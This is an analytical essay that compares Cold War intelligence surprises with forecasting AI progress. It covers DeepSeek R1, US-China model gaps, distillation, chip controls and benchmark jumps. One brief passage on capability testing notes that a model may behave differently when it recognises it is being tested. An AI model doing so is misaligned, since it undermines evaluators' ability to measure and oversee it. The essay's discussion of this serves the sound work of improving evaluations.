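A government that expects occasional surprises can put less effort into forecasting and more into preparing for wrong forecasts. It can start with Handel's simple rule, which is to assume that the enemy knows as much as one's own side. Handel drew the rule from Germany's decision to stop work on radar-reflecting foil. In the passage that the National Academies quote, he argues for staying a step ahead instead of delaying research, testing and production for fear that a new weapon will favour the enemy.

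Handel's rule works fairly well for judging what a rival can build. In June 1953 it would have led the agencies to assume that a Soviet hydrogen programme existed, whatever the evidence. It would also have been a reasonable guide to the atomic bomb, because Fuchs had given Soviet scientists much of what the Americans knew. But a country that knows how to build a missile still has to decide how many to build. When the agencies wrote in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within a few years, they were in effect applying the rule to Soviet production. The rule is therefore a safer basis for research, which is fairly cheap, than for producing weapons in large numbers.

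Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel, argues in *On Flexibility* that armies depend too heavily on intelligence and on predictions of the next battlefield, and that this makes surprise more likely. He would rely less on assumptions about the enemy and plan forces that can recover quickly. Such forces need doctrine that allows for several ways of fighting, equipment and units that commanders can adapt, and commanders who can change their minds under pressure.

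Finkel's argument suits battles, in which an army can lose the first encounter and adapt before the next. A country hit by hundreds of nuclear missiles might have no chance to adapt. The nearest equivalent in 1960 was a force that could survive the first strike, such as bombers on alert or missiles in submarines. Such a force would have been valuable whether the Soviet Union had four ICBMs or 400, so Washington could justify it without a good estimate of Soviet missile numbers. But it needed a good estimate to decide how many Minuteman missiles to build.

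The decision to prepare can be put as a rough rule. Preparing is worthwhile if

chance of the threat > cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent

If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, it is justified whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor, weighing false alarms against missed attacks. It finds that the attack's consequences mattered greatly even though its probability was relatively low. Barnea likewise argues that Israeli officers should have ordered an alert at dawn on 7 October 2023, even though they thought an attack unlikely.

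Modest precautions of this kind have worked. In early October 1973, Israeli intelligence did not expect war, but commanders sent an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights and raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat thinks this reinforcement and an earlier decision to move a reserve brigade closer to the front saved the Golan.

The rule is much less helpful when the possible loss is the destruction of the country, because almost any expense then seems justified. By that reasoning, the Gaither panel's $44 billion programme was justified, and so was one twice the size. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes how some American estimators reasoned similarly, leaning towards the worst plausible threat because they believed that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only lead to overspending on defence.

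Overestimating a rival as a precaution can increase the danger by prompting the rival to build more weapons. *Watching the Bear* notes that analysts rarely recognised that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. The Israeli scholar Yehezkel Dror, whom Finkel quotes in his first chapter, *Prediction and Intelligence*, considers this a common failure in military planning. After the missile gap, the Soviet Union set out to match a much larger American force. It is hard to measure how much the American overestimate contributed, because both countries had other reasons for building missiles.

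Even with flexible forces and cautious assumptions, leaders need good estimates to know when they have prepared enough. In 1961, only satellite photographs could show them how small the Soviet force was.

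## When a rival country's AI is better than expected

American officials faced this problem again on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons in writing before it answers. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1, a leading American model, on several tests and cost far less to develop. Until then, the conventional view was that American companies were safely ahead because they could afford far more computing power and Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* reports that observers compared the release to a "Sputnik moment".

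DeepSeek's R1 was probably more like the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 than Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched a satellite before anyone else, but its bomb repeated an American achievement sooner than officials expected. DeepSeek was also catching up. OpenAI had released a first version of o1 in September 2024 and announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 appeared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

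The reaction was much closer to that of 1957. Defense One (2025) reports that investors sold shares in the major AI companies, which lost more than $1 trillion in value, and that President Trump called the release a "wakeup call".

### Who was surprised

DeepSeek had been fairly open about its work. In December 2024 it published V3, the model on which it built R1. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that the 31 most important members of its team averaged more than 1,500 citations each, so other scientists clearly knew their papers. Only 24 per cent of DeepSeek's contributors had ties to the United States, which may be one reason American officials knew less about them.

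Langan Riekhof and Lin conclude that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers. Papers, patents and business activity had shown China's progress as it happened, and the two blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and the people who followed that evidence. They may be right, but the explanation also suits their project, since Stanford University (2026) describes the new laboratory they help lead as a way to bring such people together.

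The claim about researchers is harder to accept as stated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, from the end of January 2025, described "many researchers and investors" as stunned. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* calls DeepSeek an open secret, yet finds that R1 surprised technology leaders whose companies closely monitor competitors' papers. A forum post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collects failed predictions from people who think about AI risk, including one that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk.

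Langan Riekhof and Lin support their claim with a discussion among Stanford academics published on 13 February, more than three weeks after R1's release. By then hindsight could have made it seem more predictable than it was. Specialists probably knew that DeepSeek was good but did not expect it to match o1 within months.

Unlike the best forecasts before Sputnik, which were secret, the evidence in 2025 was public, but few of the people who needed it had read it. DeepSeek's claim of low costs alarmed investors in late January, a month after the company had published it in its report on V3.

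### What DeepSeek had achieved

The claim about performance largely held up. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released eleven days later, scores 141, a difference within the margin of error. The full o3, which OpenAI released that April, scores 147.

Claims about cost caused more confusion. DeepSeek estimated in its report that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 trillion trillion calculations. Over those hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second, which is plausible for the type DeepSeek used. But DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget is a little like comparing the cost of the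 plutonium in one bomb with the cost of the wartime bomb project.

R1 was efficient for its time. By Epoch AI's estimates, training it took about a fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and it scored much higher. Yet in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which took only slightly more computing than R1 and scored about the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also doubts that DeepSeek's models are strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency.

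The first detailed government evaluation came in September 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, added that DeepSeek's models lagged in cost and security. This does not refute what DeepSeek claimed in January, because American companies had released better models in the eight months between, and CAISI measured the cost of using a model rather than the cost of training one.

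### Chips and uranium

Langan Riekhof and Lin trace the surprise to an assumption that better hardware is always the answer. DeepSeek's engineers were cut off from the best chips, so they fitted their software closely to the chips they had. The technique was decades old, but programmers had largely dropped it as computing power became cheap. American observers had not considered that Chinese engineers might work differently from their own, a clear case of mirror-imaging.

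Analysts who estimated Soviet uranium supplies in the 1940s likewise concluded that a shortage would delay the bomb by years. The Soviet Union used labour to make up for its poor ore, much as DeepSeek later used software to make up for weaker chips.

A shortage of chips, like a shortage of uranium, limits quantity more than it delays a first success. R1 needed fairly little computing, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a company with few chips has more trouble running experiments, training larger models and serving many customers. In one year, the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

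Unlike the uranium shortage, which was largely imaginary, the chip shortage is real. Chinese companies eased it by renting American chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for this, at a threshold that The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives as roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the developer Moonshot AI loses this access altogether, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That claim comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Chinese companies have some reason to blame Washington for delays. Even so, an official who concluded from R1 that chips no longer matter would probably be making the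 opposite mistake.

### Learning from American models

Chinese developers have also used American models to train their own through distillation, in which a weaker "student" model is trained on answers from a stronger "teacher". Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found the practice widespread. In one November 2024 paper, published two months before R1, researchers in Shanghai described turning about 5,000 selected answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Chinese model.

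Distillation makes R1 a weaker test of the chip controls. A company that trains on answers from another company's model needs less computing power than one that has to work them out itself, so a good Chinese model can appear even while the controls are working. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

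DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October 2026 that they were three to six months behind the best American models and might be nine months behind without distillation. If so, distillation saved them three to six months. The nearest Soviet parallel is Klaus Fuchs's spying, which historians think saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two. Unlike spying, distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use and can block it once they notice it. The News International reports that Anthropic intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese companies. None of these figures shows how much R1 itself benefited from American models.

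### Measuring the gap

Published measures of the gap between Chinese and American models differ widely. Some compare test scores and give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports one such figure from Stanford's AI Index, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports another from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a third. Other measures find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level and give the gap in months. Epoch AI, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) use this method, and Clark (2026) quotes AISI's results in *Import AI 465*.

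| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Stanford, in The Next Web | Best models' scores | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models' scores | 6% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
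| July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark | Two Chinese models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Best models' scores | About 3% |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers, in The News International | Their own models | 3 to 6 months |

The percentages are the less useful of the two because they depend heavily on how hard the tests are, and averaging over enough easy tests will make the gap look small. In CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, the Chinese model scored 96 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, the scores were 44 and 78.

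CAISI (2026) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every task along with the ability of every model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task where V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

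The choice of tests still matters a great deal. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand and included some private ones that developers could not have trained on. But outsiders cannot inspect the private tests either, and The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects that CAISI, a US government centre, has a political agenda. CAISI's next major result is some evidence against this. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the Chinese model level with one OpenAI had released six months earlier, a smaller gap than CAISI had found in May.

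Relying on release dates is another weakness, since companies may hold back finished models. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap in spring 2026 at under two months by release dates, but at about six months after counting Mythos, a model that Anthropic was already using internally in February.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In early 2026, the best models with openly published weights (the numbers that make a model work) trailed the best closed models by eight points on Epoch AI's index, or about four months. If the leading models had improved half as fast, the same eight-point gap would have represented a lag of about eight months.

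The measured gap between American and Chinese models is also a poor guide to what China could do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish abilities that rest on Chinese chips, talent and data from those that come from American models, smuggled chips or espionage. They ask instead what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A Chinese developer that relies mostly on distilling American models would slow down too, while one that relies on its own research might overtake them.

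Together, the measurements in months suggest that the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind in mid-2026, and further behind on new and difficult tasks than on familiar ones.

### Who gains from alarm

In the late 1950s, the armed services that wanted more missiles also gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Some of those making claims about Chinese AI also have an interest in how they are received. In July 2026, Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap and urged tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The Center for Data Innovation's *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can't Afford to Get Wrong* (2025) used DeepSeek's R1 to argue that Washington should avoid antitrust action and burdensome AI rules. Chinese developers also benefit, because a reputation for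 matching the Americans attracts customers and investors.

Other people benefit from the opposite claim. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who credited President Trump's AI policy for the 2025 evaluation and presented the results as proof of American dominance. A claim can still be true when the person making it benefits from it. For example, the UK institute's figures support Anthropic's warning. They put the gap in cyber skills at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026.

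*The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon*, an opinion article from GovCIO Media, treats the panic over R1 as a model for Chinese influence operations. Khrushchev's missile claims are the obvious precedent, though an imperfect one. He could exaggerate because outsiders couldn't count his missiles, whereas DeepSeek gave R1 away, so anyone with enough computing power could test it.

### Checking the claims

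The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, causing alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports.

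A week after the announcement, the British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These early results came from a few cyber tests and could not show whether K3 had caught up in other work. Still, they provided some evidence within a week, whereas American intelligence had needed about four years to disprove the missile gap.

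K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, and governments that look only at how far behind it is may overlook this.

CAISI is now explicitly required to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposes going further by having the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation published by Huxiu (2026). The report estimates that Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind.

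The CIA and its partner agencies keep most of their methods for following Chinese AI secret. The Washington Times (2025) reported that policymakers were slowly acknowledging how little they knew about work inside private laboratories. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuously monitoring papers, patents and business activity, and having scientists and engineers work as if they were a competitor, under its constraints. A team told to build the best model it could with the chips available in China might have questioned the hardware assumption before January 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that such exercises fail when participants know too little about the rival and act as they would themselves.

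Analysts can test a downloaded model, but they cannot learn from it how many chips its developers used, what they spent or whether they have a better model they have not released. To answer these questions, they still need indirect evidence of the kind analysts once gathered about Soviet factories. The Washington Times reports that the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, have mapped 207 Chinese AI data centres. Such a map can help analysts estimate how much computing power China has, but not which models its companies will train with it.

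## Forecasting jumps in AI capability

A new AI model can surprise both its developers and their rivals. The Soviet designers of the layered bomb could predict its yield fairly well, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a model will be able to do. They have to train it and then test it, and they can misread the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, yet it scored so badly on a set of puzzle games that its developers were confused. When they switched on two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions, its score tripled.

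An AI capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is much larger, or comes much earlier, than informed forecasters expected. Forecasters can draw some lessons from the Soviet cases about anticipating such jumps, but differences between the two problems affect how far those lessons apply.

### How AI differs from the Soviet programmes

American estimators in the 1950s had to guess what the leaders of a single adversary would decide. AI forecasters follow several competing companies in at least two countries, and no single government controls how fast they advance. Handel's advice to assume that a rival knows as much as oneself helps little when nobody yet knows what the next model will be able to do.

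A first atomic test is also a clear event with a date, whereas AI has no fixed endpoint. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimates in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The two milestones could be years apart, so forecasters who give different dates do not necessarily disagree.

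However, AI forecasters have far more public evidence. Epoch AI publishes dated scores for well over a hundred models, while the American agencies admitted in March 1957 that they had almost no positive intelligence on Soviet missiles. AI forecasters also often learn within a year whether they were right.

### Forecasts and results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent.

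Four questions is a small sample, but the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30.

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The table includes some of the graded numerical predictions.

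| Source of forecast | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance (specialists), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
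| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
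| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

The AI Digest respondents predicted test scores more accurately than AI's effects in the world. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. By contrast, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, participants in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on tests but not on other measures, such as computing power.

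In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August the group raised its estimate to 70 to 90 per cent, and calculated that at 75 per cent the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group was grading its own predictions, and in August it dropped some old ones, including the mid-2025 test scores that had lagged, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

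The essay *Situational Awareness*, which in 2024 predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, grades three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, two as still open, and two as too recent to judge. It grades one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

One mathematical result came much earlier than specialists expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists and technologists. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that the panel's experts gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. These are seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, about a year after the panel's report,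 mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Spread evenly over five years, the experts' 20 per cent comes to about 4 per cent a year. A single unlikely event does not prove that a forecast was bad, but this forecast repeats the error made about the Mathematical Olympiad.

### A steady index and sudden scores

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen models set new records between then and June 2026, and all of them scored within about two points of a straight-line trend, which is less than two months' progress.

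Scores on single tests have moved far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best models scored under 1 per cent. By early September, ARC Prize had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in November.

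The 100 per cent score came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their reasoning between requests. On the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Comparing the March score with 100 per cent therefore exaggerates the improvement, but a rise from under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent in eight months is still a jump.

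Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose almost as suddenly. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for each of two slightly older models. One release therefore accounted for about half of the rise over thirteen months. On Epoch AI's index, the same release scored only five points above the previous record.

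Some apparent jumps come from following a single company. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems in early 2026, and its Fable 5, released that June, scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, had already reached about 75 per cent.

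The index is smoother partly because it averages abilities that improve at different times. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject and gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where an Anthropic model was ahead. A forecaster who can predict the index quite well may therefore still not know which ability will improve next.

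### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Many tests give no credit for a task that is nearly right, and this alone can turn steady improvement into a sudden rise. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. Then

chance of passing = (1 − chance of a mistake at each step)^50

Now suppose developers halve the rate of mistakes every six months, starting from one step in ten.

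| Months | Steps done correctly | Whole tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 8% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 18 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 73% |

A forecaster who saw only the last column would think the model useless at first, then see it pass most tasks within a year and a half. A forecaster who counted mistakes at each step would have seen them halve every six months and could have predicted the result from the start. The Remote Labor Index counts only whole projects, so this effect may explain part of its rise. The effect is weaker in real models because they can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

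The scoring explains only part of the jump. A client pays for a finished project, and an attacker needs every step of a break-in to work. Smooth progress in the underlying skill can therefore have sudden consequences, just as a country that accumulates plutonium steadily cannot build a bomb until it has enough.

### Resting a date on one bottleneck

In 1949 American analysts added three years to their estimated date for the first Soviet bomb, mainly because they believed uranium was scarce. Until 2026 the AI Futures Project's model also depended on one quantity, the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, and nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before an Automated Coder existed. In August of that year the group added the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their engineers.

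The uplift measure shows how much a date can depend on one uncertain number. One of the forecasters takes the present uplift to be 2, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

which gives about 21 months. But a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13.

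Using several measures helps only if they can be wrong in different ways. The same forecaster became a little more confident when all three gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its views. The ore and calcium figures of 1949 were better in this respect because they were separate enough to give different results.

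Some bottlenecks are real. Chinese companies lack chips, and another of the group's forecasters suspects that AI's poor judgment and reliability could hold back automated programming even as AI's technical skill grows. Forecasters have to account for such limits, but they can also calculate a second date that leaves them out. If the two dates are years apart, the evidence for the bottleneck deserves most of their attention.

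### What AI could do and what it will do

In December 1957 the American agencies did not clearly distinguish what Soviet factories could build from what they would build. The AI Futures Project found a similar confusion in its own work. Its members had never settled whether their dates for AI milestones were the ones they expected or the earliest the technology would allow. Since August 2026 their dates have assumed the fastest feasible pace, with no government action to slow AI down, for example.

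The group thinks such forecasts are more informative, but they are harder to prove wrong. If an Automated Coder arrives late, the forecasters can say someone chose to go slower. American estimates of when the Soviet Union "could" orbit a satellite had the same defect. Officials deciding when to have new rules ready also need a forecast of what will probably happen, allowing for delays.

Forecasters can go wrong by mixing judgments about models' abilities with judgments about companies' intentions. Many AI Digest respondents gave low figures for Cybench because they wrongly thought companies would not want to publish high scores in hacking. Separate forecasts of what models could score and what companies would publish would have shown which judgment was wrong.

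The distinction also applies to what AI can do on a test and what it does at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models averaged 65 per cent in October 2026. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. But practical use can also exceed expectations. The AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost twice the forecast.

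### Detection when nobody expects an event

The nearest equivalent in AI to the US Air Force's air-sampling flights of 1949 is testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release, even if no one expects it to have them. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help non-experts much. A company that tested only for what forecasters thought likely might have missed the risk.

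A capability test is less dependable than an air filter that collects bomb debris, though, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and testers can easily run the test badly. No leading model had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game on the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels after OpenAI changed the settings. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, much as the failed search for missile bases was weak evidence that there were none when the U-2 had photographed so little of the Soviet Union.

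Safeguards can also interfere with measurement. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 to refuse some requests or pass them to an older model. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which had pre-launch access, encountered these refusals or handoffs on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure the model itself or the product customers would use.

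False alarms are another difficulty. The Air Force could tolerate 111 of them before its first real detection because each caused so little disruption. A company that delays a model for weeks after each doubtful result suffers much more disruption, so it has a reason to make its tests less sensitive. It could reduce the disruption by running quick, sensitive tests first and following them with slower, more careful ones, roughly as the Air Force did.

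Unreleased AI models can leave forecasters uninformed, as secrecy did in 1949. Most outside evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. People who know about such a model may be unable to tell forecasters, as happened with the CIA's analysts that September. The AI Digest survey had a similar problem on a small scale. It first gave the best FrontierMath score as 2 per cent. OpenAI then announced a model that scored 24 per cent, and the organisers took several weeks to update their figures. Early respondents started from a number that OpenAI's staff presumably knew was out of date.

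Unreleased models can still leave traces. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a sharp rise in published software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, and took it as a sign that AI was finding such flaws on a large scale. This is weaker evidence than radioactive dust, because reports may also rise when more people are looking for flaws. Competition also limits secrecy. The AI Futures Project had imagined the leading company being three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 it put the real lead at two months or less. If one company hides a new ability, another may soon release a model that has it.

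### Overcorrection

Albert Wohlstetter thought American missile estimators had overcorrected, and AI forecasters embarrassed by the results of the 2022 tournament could also overcorrect by making every predicted date earlier. In 2025, earlier dates would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and revenue but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified. However, the forecasts that predicted overly fast progress do not show that anyone had overcorrected, because they mostly came from different people.

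A simple defence is to extend the existing trend and depart from it only for a good reason. Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, this rule beat the typical individual forecaster. Part of its success came from questions about things that change slowly.

The rule fails when the trend changes. Before OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, which models had already reached in April 2025, while the newer trend gives 168. Epoch AI reported evidence of the acceleration in April 2026, 19 months after it began. A forecaster determined not to overreact could have dismissed the first reasoning models as a lucky result and predicted far too little progress for the next two years.

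Claude Fable 5.2 poses the same problem now. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave it a score of 174, which is six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. That is at the very top of the range where Epoch AI expected nine out of ten record models to fall. Some of the excess may come from revisions to the scale, since GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169. One high score is a reason to allow for faster progress, but it would take two or three more to justify redrawing the trend line.

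Forecasters can decide in advance how many such results they would need. The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a related practice, asking the same panel a question from its first survey again within a year. Keeping both sets of answers lets readers see how much the panel changed its answers and, later, judge whether it changed them too much.
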